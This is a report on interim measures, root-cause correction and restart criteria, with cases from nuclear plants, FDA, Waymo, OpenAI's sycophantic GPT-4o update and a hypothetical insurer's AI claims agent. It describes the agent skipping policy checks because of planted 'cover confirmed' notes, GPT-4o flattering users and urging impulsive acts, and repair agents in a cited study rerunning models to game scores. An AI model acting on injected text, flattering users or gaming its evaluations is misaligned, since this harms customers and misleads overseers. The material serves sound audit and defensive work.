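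GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) found a plant that had used fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals in its barriers. GAO visited 10 of the 65 nuclear sites, which weren't a representative sample, so the report can't show how common this was. NRC didn't know either, because it had no central record of interim measures like these. Its resident inspectors told GAO they always knew which ones were in place at their own plants, but headquarters rarely looked at the information.

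Quite possibly, nobody ever decided on five years. The NRC's rules required plants to correct fire-protection faults promptly but set no limit on the temporary measures and had no provision to compel a repair. Under its guidance, the NRC would consider enforcement if a plant missed the first available opportunity to make the repair without a good reason.

Some repairs were also hard to make. Many fire watches began after tests showed that Thermo-Lag, a widely used cable wrap, didn't resist fire for as long as it should. NRC's Inspector General found that NRC and the plants had accepted falsified test results for it. NRC then took more than ten years to run large-scale tests on Hemyc, another common wrap, and direct plants to act. A plant could reasonably hesitate to install a new wrap until somebody settled which ones worked.

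GAO recommended that NRC define how long plants could rely on interim measures and set deadlines for ending them. NRC's chairman replied that long-term use was "not ideal" but raised no safety concern, because plants have several layers of fire protection and inspectors check a sample of the measures (Klein 2008). In April 2009 NRC went further and told Congress that adequate measures give comparable protection "regardless of how long" they last. GAO lists its recommendation as closed and not implemented.

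NRC had some evidence for its position. It classified all 125 fires that plants reported from 1995 to 2007 as having limited safety significance, and none since Browns Ferry had threatened a safe shutdown. But a record with few serious fires doesn't show how well a tired employee on patrol would respond to one. NRC officials told GAO that they preferred barriers to human action because barriers are more reliable, and NRC inspectors had criticised some plants for relying too heavily on hourly patrols. If a watch is even slightly worse than a sound barrier, the extra risk grows with every month it continues, and five years is about 600 times as long as the 72 hours allowed for a diesel.

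GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) reports that NRC began to collect figures on interim measures, counting a measure as long-term after 18 months. The number of plant areas relying on long-term measures rose between June and December 2011. Officials expected it to fall after November 2012, the deadline for a related set of repairs. By August 2012 they were no longer sure, because a planned survey of those repairs might uncover more work.

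A plant could also end a fire watch without a repair by asking NRC for an exemption from the rule. By 2001 NRC had granted more than 900 exemptions from its fire regulations. Some may have been too generous, but in each case the operator had to apply and NRC had to decide, whereas a fire watch in its sixth year is in effect an exemption that nobody has approved. Any interim measure could end with the same choice between making the repair, stopping the system, and persuading someone with authority to change the criterion and sign for it.

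### What an AI operator can do on the day

An AI operator can often restrict a system within minutes, without waiting for a replacement part. The table lists seven measures, most of which work for both public products and internal company systems.

| Measure | What it covers | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | The tasks or users for which the fault does most harm | Staff take over those tasks, or nobody does them | The same fault in the remaining tasks |
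| Fewer permissions | Any action the system can no longer take | People have to complete those actions | Bad advice that a person then follows |
| Lower volume | The number of failures in a day | A backlog | The failure rate, and any single failure that is a disaster by itself |
| Human approval | Errors that a person can recognise in the time available | Staff hours and delay | Errors that look correct, and lapses of attention |
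| Automated checks | Every case, for conditions that someone can write as a rule | Programming, testing and false alarms | Whatever the rule doesn't describe |
| Return to an earlier version | Faults that arrived with a recent change | Later improvements, including security fixes | Older faults |
| Closer logging | Failures that nobody would otherwise notice | Storage, some privacy, and time to read the logs | Everything until someone reads the log and acts |

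Removing a permission is usually the most dependable of these measures, because it works whatever the reason for the model's behaviour. The bank's assistant in the earlier example couldn't pay a stranger even if a jailbreak caused it to try. An instruction in the prompt not to pay strangers relies on the same model whose behaviour is in question. It may be worth adding, since it takes a minute, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard. The operator also has to look for other routes to the same action. An assistant without its payment tool may still get the money sent by emailing the accounts department.

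Narrowing the scope works well when the auditor knows where the fault occurs. If an AI medical assistant gives poor answers about children's doses, the operator can send every question about a child to a nurse. The system has to recognise those questions, but a parent may not mention the patient's age. The operator should test the sorting step on questions worded the way customers ask them before relying on it.

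A cap on volume helps with small harms that add up. If an agent makes 1.5 errors in every hundred claims, halving the number of claims will halve the number of errors. A cap does almost nothing about a model that might help one person make a poison, because one success could be enough. For a fault like that, the operator needs a measure that prevents the act or, if none is available, should stop the service or withdraw the ability.

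Going back to an earlier version works if the latest change introduced the fault, which the operator can check by running the auditor's failed cases on the old version. But the old version may have been replaced because of its own faults, and it may never have run with the current tools and prompt. It is in effect a new deployment and needs at least a short test before customers use it.

Extra logging prevents nothing by itself. Monitoring of the kind OpenAI added in 2026 is useful if somebody reads the alarms in time to intervene and has the authority to do so. An operator whose only interim measure is extra logging has chosen to keep the system running and find out sooner what went wrong. That can be sensible for a moderate fault with reversible effects, but not for one that could kill.

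### The claims agent's first month

The hypothetical insurer's agent skips its policy check on about 300 of its 20,000 monthly payments. The auditor graded the finding as serious, so the insurer has two working days to put an interim measure in place. It chooses to have staff review and approve every claim above $500 before payment, starting the next morning. Reviewing these 5,000 claims at three minutes each takes 250 hours a month.

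A reviewer looks up the policy herself and confirms that it was in force and covers the loss. An error is any payment made without the agent's policy check, even if the customer turns out to be covered. Suppose the reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors, errors are equally common above and below the $500 line, and the average payment made in error is $1,200 above the line and $150 below it.

| Size of claim | Errors a month, before | Errors a month, after | Money wrongly paid, before | Money wrongly paid, after |
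|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $500 | 75 | 15 | $90,000 | $18,000 |
| $500 or less | 225 | 225 | $33,750 | $33,750 |
| Total | 300 | 240 | $123,750 | $51,750 |

The measure reduces the number of errors by a fifth and the money involved by more than half. The auditor should report both figures, because a manager defending the measure will quote only the money and a critic will quote only the errors.

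"Wrongly paid" here means paid in breach of the rule. Some of these customers were entitled to their money, since only two of the nine unchecked payments in the auditor's sample went to people whose policies had lapsed. At that rate, the review would cut the insurer's real loss from about $27,500 a month to about $11,500, saving $64 for each hour of review, perhaps a little more than the hour costs. This estimate is based on only two cases, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. On the same assumptions, extending the review to the small claims would take another 750 hours and save about $8 an hour.

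This measure would be enough if only money mattered, but the criterion requires a policy check before every payment, and 240 payments a month would still go out without one. About 50 of these small payments would go to people with lapsed policies, some of whom will have spent the money by the time the insurer asks for it back. The finding also stays serious under the grading grid, because an unchecked payment of $150 is as hard to notice as before. The $500 line also creates a new weakness, because anyone who learns of it can claim $490 to avoid the check.

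#### How many errors the reviewers catch

The 80 per cent catch rate is an assumption, and the insurer has to replace it with a measurement. If reviewers caught only half the errors above the line, the money wrongly paid would be $78,750 instead of $51,750. Even if they caught all of them, the insurer would still wrongly pay the $33,750 below the line. A catch rate for radiologists or programmers wouldn't help much, because the rate depends on how visible the error is, how long the reviewer has and how often she sees one.

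About one claim in 67 has an error, so at three minutes a claim she will see one roughly every three hours and twenty minutes. Like the employee on the hourly fire patrol, she will usually find nothing wrong, and her attention will probably be better in the first week than in the eighth. She may also stop looking up the policy if she can see that the agent has already marked a claim as checked.

The insurer can measure the catch rate by planting test claims with known errors among the real ones and blocking payment on the test claims. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 67 to 89. The extra errors may make reviewers more alert than usual, which would raise the measured rate slightly. The insurer should repeat the test every month and look at how long each review takes, because a reviewer who approves claims in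 20 seconds isn't checking policies.

#### A nightly list and an end date

The insurer can find missed checks on small claims without reading all 15,000 claims. The auditor found them by comparing payments with the policy database's query log, and a program could make the same comparison for all payments every night. It would list about ten payments a day, and doing the missing checks would take about 15 hours a month, compared with the 250 hours of review.

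The list appears only after the money has been paid out, so staff can only try to recover it. It also shows only whether the agent looked up a policy, so it would miss a case in which the agent misread one. The manual review can start tomorrow, but somebody has to write and test the nightly comparison before it can run. The insurer should begin with the review and add the comparison as soon as it works.

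Together, these measures would probably be enough for a few weeks. Errors in household claims can't kill anyone, the larger losses are under some control, and stopping the agent would make 20,000 customers a month wait while staff settle their claims by hand. The measures would not be enough for a year, because each month adds more unchecked payments and the reviewers will get used to finding nothing wrong.

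The insurer therefore writes down the terms of the interim measure on the first day. The measure is meant to catch unchecked payments above $500 before the money leaves. The head of operational risk, who isn't responsible for how quickly the claims department pays, owns it. It is tested monthly with planted claims and fails if it catches fewer than 70 per cent of them. The measure expires after 30 days. If the repair isn't ready by then, or the measure fails a test earlier, the agent loses its permission to pay and staff release each payment after checking the policy. The head of operational risk can extend the measure once, for a stated number of days, after giving a written reason and measuring the catch rate again. Any further extension has to go to the board.

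## Correcting the cause and testing the fix

The insurer has 30 days to repair its claims agent before the interim measure expires. An auditor shouldn't accept the fault as fixed just because the insurer has told the agent more firmly to check every policy and the agent has then handled the nine failed claims correctly. That doesn't show why the agent skipped the checks or whether it will skip others later. Makers of medicines and medical devices face the same two questions whenever FDA finds a fault in one of their factories.

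### How FDA follows a fault to its cause

At the end of an inspection, FDA investigators give the company a Form 483, a list of conditions they think may break the law. The form isn't the agency's final decision, and the company has no legal duty to reply. But if a reply arrives within 15 business days, FDA generally considers it before deciding whether to send a warning letter. Few repairs are complete by then, so the company uses the reply to explain what it has corrected, what it knows about the cause, and what it will do next and by when.

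Suppose an investigator finds that a maker of infusion pumps shipped 40 pumps with alarms too quiet to hear across a ward. Replacing the 40 speakers is the correction. The company's engineers then discover that a supplier changed the part and that the purchasing department approved the change without consulting them. The extent of condition includes other pumps with the same speaker and every other part that purchasing approved without consulting the engineers. The manufacturing rules for medicines explicitly require this step when a batch fails without explanation. The company must extend its investigation to other batches and products that may share the fault, even if it has already shipped them.

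The action plan gives each change an owner and a date. Here, an engineer might have to approve every change of part from 1 March. The company then needs an effectiveness check, which does more than confirm that the new procedure exists. Six months later, somebody could check whether an engineer approved every change of part since March, and measure the alarms on newly built pumps. If an alarm is still too quiet, either the company identified the wrong cause or its action didn't remove the right one.

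FDA can close out a warning letter by sending a close-out letter, but only after verifying that the company has made the corrections, usually by inspecting again. FDA can still take action if the fault returns.

Since 2 February 2026, American device makers have followed a new quality rule, the Quality Management System Regulation, which takes most of its requirements from the international standard ISO 13485. The steps of corrective action are largely the same as before. The company must find the cause, act on it, review whether the action worked, and verify that it hasn't made the device less safe. FDA can now inspect internal audit reports, which the old rule exempted. This may tempt internal auditors to write more blandly, but it lets inspectors see which faults the company had already found and what it did about them.

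### Finding the cause of an AI fault

The pump engineers could compare the old speaker directly with the new one. An AI fault may come from the model's training, the prompt, a tool, the permissions, the process around the model, or several of these together. For the claims agent, the engineers could test each possible cause separately.

| Where the cause may lie | What might have happened | How to test it |
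|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learned to drop steps that rarely change the answer | Run a different model with the same prompt and tools |
| Prompt | One instruction tells the agent not to repeat work that others have done | Remove the instruction and run the failed claims again |
| Tools | The policy database sometimes fails to answer, and the agent carries on | Make the database fail on purpose |
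| Permissions | The agent can pay without a check | Order a test payment without a policy query |
| Process | Nobody counts the missing checks | Ask who would have noticed, and when |

Suppose the engineers compare the nine failed claims with the others and notice that seven contain an insurance broker's note with the words "cover confirmed". About 6 per cent of all claims contain such a note. The engineers take 200 of these claims and run each one twice, with the note and without it. The agent skips the policy check 39 times with the note and once without it. This is much better evidence of the cause than the agent's own explanation.

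The agent skips the check because it accepts a statement in the file instead. The obvious fix, a line in the prompt telling it to ignore "cover confirmed", would leave that cause in place. The agent might then pass the test on all 200 claims and still skip the check when a broker writes "policy valid, see attached". A dishonest customer could write such a statement too.

A better corrective action is to add the missing lock to the payment system, so that it releases money only after a recorded policy query for that claim. The lock works whatever the broker writes and whichever model version is running. But the agent could still open the wrong policy, or open the right one and ignore its terms, so the insurer would need people to repeat the agent's checks to find the remaining errors.

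The extent of condition is wider than the nine claims. The insurer should check whether the agent read the right policy for the other 591 claims in the auditor's sample. It should also check earlier months, any other agent that uses the same payment system, and other steps the agent could skip because of a sentence in the file, such as the fraud check. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that sells failure analysis, advises companies to test whether a fix covers nearby weaknesses and to keep watching for recurrence.

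### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

A cause is harder to isolate when several changes are made at once. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

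OpenAI had checked the update with automated test sets, hands-on sessions by experienced staff, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although some of the company's researchers were working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this impression against the favorable results and released the update.

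In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to a combination of changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user trial was a poor test for this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings, and a model trained to win approval will tend to score well on them.

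As an interim measure, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, and this correction took about 24 hours. The rollback did not prevent the next update from causing the same problem, so the corrective action had to change the launch criteria. OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and personality, even if the only evidence is an indirect measurement or a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional early trial for some releases.

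These changes fit the cause fairly well, since the company had trusted good numbers over people who had noticed something the numbers didn't cover. But OpenAI's account gives no rate of sycophancy for the withdrawn version or the restored one, and no limit above which the company would block a launch, so an outsider couldn't use it for an effectiveness check.

### Waymo and the school buses

OpenAI could return to an earlier version. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, wrote new software to stop its cars from driving past school buses that were letting children on or off. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm, a folding sign on the side, is out.

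Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. The cars had long had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. As with GPT-4o, an update had disrupted behaviour that used to be sound.

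| Date | Event | Violations counted in Austin, Texas, since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the cars | |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in steps | 19 by 14 November |
| 1 December | Another car passes a stopped bus | 20 |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already have the fix | |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after wrong advice from a remote worker | 24 |
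| 25 March | Another reported violation | |
| 9 November | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the fix worked | |

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and reported no collisions. This leaves at least 7 of Austin's first 19 violations unexplained. *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (Fox 7 Austin) dates those 19 from 19 August onwards, about a month before most cars had the new release. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools have counted nine violations since May. Waymo probably found a real cause, but it is very unlikely to have been the only one.

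The school district, Austin ISD, complained that five of the 19 came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo said software updates were in place. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because the cars involved may not have received it yet. The later violations are stronger evidence. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that the 20th citation came two weeks after Waymo told the district it had fixed the problem. By mid-January the count was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

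The district put the autumn rate at 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, the roughly six school weeks between 18 November and 12 January would have produced about nine violations, and the district recorded five. If the fix had done nothing, there would still have been about a 12 per cent chance of five or fewer violations. The counts are too small to measure how much the fix helped, but it didn't end the violations.

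The violation of 12 January had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary federal accident report, the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. A fix that stops the car from moving off to make way for the bus would not prevent this kind of violation. Corrective action would also have to cover the remote workers' training, what they can see, or whether their answer may overrule the car's own cameras.

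The district wanted Waymo to take a simple interim measure and keep its cars off the road when school buses were running. On 24 November, Topka (2025) asked on NHTSA's behalf, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether Waymo had done so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to stop operating at those times because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports Waymo's defence that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, and do so more safely than human drivers. That may well be true, and it bears on how severe the fault is, but it isn't evidence that the fix worked.

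NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed. The published Austin figures don't show such a majority, so NHTSA presumably has other reports or counts incidents differently. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes a violation on March 25. The months since then are encouraging, but they include the summer holidays and don't show which of Waymo's changes made the difference.

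On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for cars that drive into closed freeway lanes and one for cars that mishandle a police officer's directions. It was still working on the freeway fix. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company had halted freeway driving nationwide after California banned its cars from the state's freeways.

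### Tests that the developer has not seen

The buses' cameras were a good test of Waymo's fix because Waymo didn't choose what they recorded. The insurer's engineers have the nine failed claims and the 200 with brokers' notes. They will adjust the agent until it handles all of them, so passing them again will prove very little, even if nobody cheats. The auditor can keep the old claims to catch an obvious failure, but she needs claims the insurer hasn't seen for her verdict. If the agent fails and she shows the engineers which claims it got wrong, she can't base a later verdict on those claims either.

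*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study published in August 2026, shows how to build a hidden test into the repair. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repair ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For up to 48 hours, an agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

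For each fault, the agents worked against three to five sets of test scores. The measure of success was how much of the gap to a perfect score the repair closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises a repair that works on only some tests. If a repair closes 50, 50 and 2 per cent of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 34 per cent but the geometric mean is only 17 per cent. If any test shows no improvement, the geometric mean is zero.

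The researchers then checked whether the repairs held beyond these tests. On a test the agents never saw, the top-scoring method beat the unrepaired model for all ten faults. The repairs also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to try to draw bad behaviour out of another. The repaired models did better for almost every fault and length of conversation. But when agents worked against only one test, the repair didn't carry over.

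Chen and colleagues rejected any repair method that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction following. The methods they chose still lowered the instruction-following score for all ten faults, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. With 200 questions, the instruction-following test could reliably detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. They acknowledge that the test can rule out a collapse but can't certify that nothing has changed. An insurer would want a much larger test before accepting a repair like this, because an agent that follows fewer instructions may start skipping something else.

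The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they ran the same model again to try for a better score. A company does the same thing when it retests an unchanged system until it passes.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, against 20 per cent for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65 per cent on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72, but the agent was optimising against Petri itself. The results on hidden tests are better evidence, though they come from small models. The researchers also didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive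 further training on other tasks.

### How many claims it takes to prove a fix

The insurer now has a lock on its payment system and an agent that no longer accepts a broker's word. Suppose the insurer and the auditor agree before any test that errors must make up less than 0.2 per cent of the agent's payments. This would be at most 40 errors a month, down from about 300. An error is now any payment the agent made without looking up the right policy, or contrary to what the policy said.

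If the true rate were exactly 0.2 per cent, each claim would have a 99.8 per cent chance of being free of error. The chance of seeing no error in *n* claims would be 0.998ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at 1,497 claims. So about 1,500 new claims without an error are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below the limit. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answer. If the auditor allows one error, she needs about 2,370 claims.

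She has to choose between these tests in advance. If she plans for 1,500, sees one error and then extends the test to 2,370, an agent exactly at the limit will pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. Repeating the whole test is worse, because an agent at the limit has a 23 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts on new claims.

The no-error test can also fail good repairs. A fix that cuts the error rate to 0.1 per cent, half the permitted level, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 1,500 claims without an error. To pass four times out of five, the agent would have to average no more than about one error in 6,700 claims. Larger tests that allow some errors are fairer, but they take more work.

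| Errors allowed | New claims needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing at 0.05% | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 22% | 47% | 150 |
| 1 | 2,370 | 32% | 67% | 237 |
| 5 | 5,260 | 57% | 95% | 526 |
| 10 | 8,480 | 77% | Over 99% | 848 |

The hours are based on two people checking each claim separately, at three minutes each. One checker isn't enough, because the sample size calculation depends on finding every error. If a single checker catches only 80 per cent of them, the no-error test needs about 1,870 claims instead of 1,500.

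The insurer can accept a small test that will probably reject a good fix, or pay for a large test and keep the interim measure in place during it. It could also argue for a looser limit. At 0.5 per cent, about 600 claims without an error would be enough, and a fix that achieves 0.1 per cent would pass 55 per cent of the time. But a limit chosen because it is cheap to test does not reflect how much harm the insurer is willing to risk. For faults that can kill, even the large test may be too small, since a limit of one error in a million would require about three million cases without an error. An operator then has to rely on removing permissions and on other controls that it can test directly.

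The losses from a wrongly paid household claim are small and partly recoverable, so the insurer can instead release the repaired agent gradually and count real claims towards the proof that the fix works.

### Releasing the repaired agent in stages

Before any release, the auditor tests the lock by trying every route she can find to make a payment without a policy query. She also writes 300 new claims containing statements that cover is in order, worded in ways the engineers haven't seen. If the agent checks the policy every time, its error rate on such claims is probably below 1 per cent. The random claims that follow can't replace this test, because only about 6 per cent of them contain a broker's note.

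| Stage | Claims a month | Errors a month if the fix did nothing | Errors a month at a true rate of 0.1% | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 15 | 1 | Continue after a month with at most 3 errors |
| 25% | 5,000 | 75 | 5 | Continue after a month with at most 6 errors in the 6,000 claims so far |
| 100% | 20,000 | 300 | 20 | Go back to 25% if a monthly sample of 1,500 contains 6 or more errors |

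At the 5 and 25 per cent stages, the repaired agent pays its share of the claims by itself, and two people check every payment within a day. The old version prepares the remaining claims. The interim measure will have expired by then, so staff check each policy and release the money.

The 5 per cent stage mainly guards against a repair that has failed completely. An agent still making errors at the old rate would almost never finish it with 3 or fewer errors, and the insurer would have made only about 15 unchecked payments to find out. At the 25 per cent stage, 6 errors in 6,000 claims are few enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below 0.2 per cent. A fix that reduces the error rate to 0.1 per cent has about a 60 per cent chance of passing both stages. If the agent doesn't pass, it stays at 25 per cent while the engineers look for another cause, and the count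 restarts from zero after any change to the agent.

The insurer also has to count valid claims that the agent refuses or delays. An agent that refused every claim with a broker's note would make fewer wrong payments and pass every rule in the table, but customers with valid claims would be left waiting for their money. Two people can check a sample of refusals against the policies, and the insurer can then compare the rate of wrong refusals before and after the repair.

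Checking and manual release take about 1,050 hours in the first month and 1,250 in the second. The claims manager will therefore want to skip ahead after two good weeks, but the rules don't allow it. The model's supplier may also want to replace the version under test. Because an audit conclusion lapses when the system changes, the insurer should get the supplier's promise to keep this version available until the proof is complete.

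At full volume, the monthly sample takes 150 hours. Three months later, the auditor draws her own sample of new claims for the effectiveness check. She includes claims handled by the insurer's other agents, in case one of those agents has also been accepting what a broker says without checking it.

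## Conditions for restarting reactors and returning aircraft to service

The insurer can return its repaired agent to service in stages because an early mistake costs only money. A reactor also returns to full power in stages, and an airline can first fly a repaired aircraft without passengers, but a hidden fault can kill people even at the first stage. Whoever approves the restart therefore needs most of the evidence beforehand. American regulators worked out case by case what evidence to ask for, often after a shutdown that their existing rules didn't fit.

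### Peach Bottom, before there were criteria

In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. The problem was staff conduct, not broken equipment, so to restart the plant the utility had to show that its operators would stay alert and that its managers would notice if they didn't, but nobody had written down what would count as proof.

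GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) found that the NRC had no criteria for what it or a utility should do after such a shutdown. The NRC still took many sensible steps. It approved the utility's plan for corrective action, carried out several inspections and, with the utility, held nine meetings for public comment. It also ordered the utility to reduce its maintenance backlog, which the utility then found was larger than it had thought. An independent review agreed that the plant could restart once the utility had made certain changes to equipment and procedures.

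GAO considered the NRC's actions reasonable but wanted restart criteria for the next case. A regulator can decide sensibly without criteria, as the NRC seems to have done here, but a utility can't plan its work without knowing when it will have done enough. The plant's neighbours also can't tell whether the regulator has lowered its demands to end an expensive shutdown.

### How a plant enters the restart procedure

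The NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 0350* (2023) sets out the procedure for plants that have shut down over serious performance problems or a significant event. The procedure covers plants in column 5 of the Action Matrix, and the NRC considers each quarter whether to apply it to plants in column 4. The NRC can also use it after an event that put the public at risk or when a letter or order is keeping a plant shut.

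In doubtful cases, normal oversight may be enough if the operator knows how far its problems extend and has a suitable plan. The NRC is more likely to use the restart procedure if the operator is still discovering faults. An early list of repairs will probably be incomplete, so somebody has to keep adding to it.

The head of the NRC's regional office decides whether to apply the procedure, and the director of reactor regulation at headquarters must agree. The regional head then lists in writing what the operator must do before restarting. A confirmatory action letter records steps the operator has agreed to take, while an order imposes steps by law. A plant under an order from the Commission may need the Commission's own approval to restart.

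An oversight panel then runs the case. Its chair is usually a senior regional manager, its vice chair comes from headquarters, and its members include the senior inspector stationed at the plant. The panel can decide only if the chair or vice chair and at least three other members take part, one of them from headquarters. It begins by reviewing the plant's last four quarters of inspection findings, safety statistics and correspondence. Inspectors at the operator's other plants watch for equipment problems, in case the company is diverting money from those plants to the one that is shut.

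### The restart checklist

The panel compiles a checklist of everything the operator must resolve before restart, and the regional head approves the checklist. It has eight columns, shown here as rows. The entries are invented and continue the earlier example of a pump that was out of action for 90 days.

| Column in the checklist | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Restart issue and its risk significance, sorted by area of safety | Emergency cooling pump; White |
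| Brief description | The pump could not run for 90 days because a maintenance procedure left out a step |
| Criterion for placing it on the list | A finding of White or higher |
| Who has the lead at the NRC and at the operator | Senior resident inspector; maintenance manager |
| Status of the issue | Open |
| Status of the corrective action | Pump repaired and procedure rewritten; staff have checked 9 of 14 similar pumps |
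| Date of closure | Blank |
| Inspection report number | Blank |

The pump works again, but the issue stays open because the operator hasn't finished checking whether other equipment has the same problem (the "extent of condition") and no inspector has verified the fix. A separate restart basis document explains why each issue is on the list and gives the detail the NRC needs to judge whether the operator has resolved it. For the pump, it might list the 14 similar pumps and the test each one has to pass.

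Chapter 0350 gives seven grounds for listing an issue, four of which require fairly little judgement. The panel lists any finding or condition graded White or higher, any cited violation of the licence or regulations, any safety issue that needs the NRC's formal approval before restart, and any step that the letter or order requires beforehand. The other three grounds require more judgement and apply when the operator can no longer run the plant within its approved design, when the operator's managers have failed to keep earlier serious problems from returning, or when the NRC lacks assurance that the operator will work safely.

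A White finding belongs on the list even if it has nothing to do with the shutdown. But the panel evidently has some discretion, because its meeting summaries should explain why it did or didn't select each White, Yellow or Red issue. Longer-term corrective actions can wait until after restart, and so can extra inspections that don't concern a restart issue. The panel has to record why it let an issue wait. The NRC also seeks the operator's agreement on the list, which avoids later disputes about what the list meant but gives the operator an opportunity to argue for removing issues.

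### Approval and the months afterwards

When the operator thinks it has finished the corrective actions, it assesses its own readiness. The NRC independently verifies those actions, sends at least one team to inspect the plant's readiness, and considers watching the startup around the clock. After these checks, the panel holds a public meeting near the plant. It also asks NRC staff whether they have concerns about a restart.

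The panel then gives the regional head a written recommendation with its reasons. She can approve the restart only if the director of reactor regulation and a deputy executive director agree. A plant under an order may need approval from more senior officials, and none of the officials involved has a target for selling electricity.

Closer oversight usually continues for one or two quarters after restart, partly because the NRC lacks many of its usual statistics at first. According to the NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 2562* (2025), the agency's measure of unplanned shutdowns isn't valid until a reactor has run for 2,400 hours, which typically takes two quarters. An index of safety system performance needs at least four quarters of data.

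The panel sets criteria for ending the procedure at each plant. The operator should have an effective long-range improvement programme and make sufficient use of its corrective action system. It should also have run the plant safely, with performance improving overall, and have adequate controls on the problems that caused the shutdown. The regional head decides whether the plant has met these criteria, and her closing letter lists the inspections planned for the next 18 months.

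### Davis-Besse and the postponed inspection

In 2001 engineers found cracks in the nozzles of several reactors. These short tubes pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran all the way around a nozzle, the pressure could shoot it out of the lid, and coolant would pour from the hole. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but in late November the two sides agreed that it could run until 16 February 2002.

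FirstEnergy accepted interim measures in return. It lowered the coolant temperature slightly to slow any cracking and kept backup safety equipment available. It also assigned an operator to switch the emergency cooling to recirculation if the reactor lost its coolant. During recirculation, pumps draw the spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the reactor building and send it back through the reactor.

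These were reasonable precautions against cracked nozzles. After the plant stopped, workers did find cracks, and in early March they also found a cavity in the lid. Boric acid in the coolant had leaked through a nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressure, and it wasn't designed to do so. The slightly lower temperature did not protect against this kind of damage.

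The agreement had postponed the inspection that would have revealed the hole. A photograph from the plant's refuelling in 2000 already showed rust-coloured deposits running down from the lid. In a 2006 agreement with prosecutors, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary acknowledged that employees had knowingly misled the NRC when they argued for the delay. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed this conclusion.

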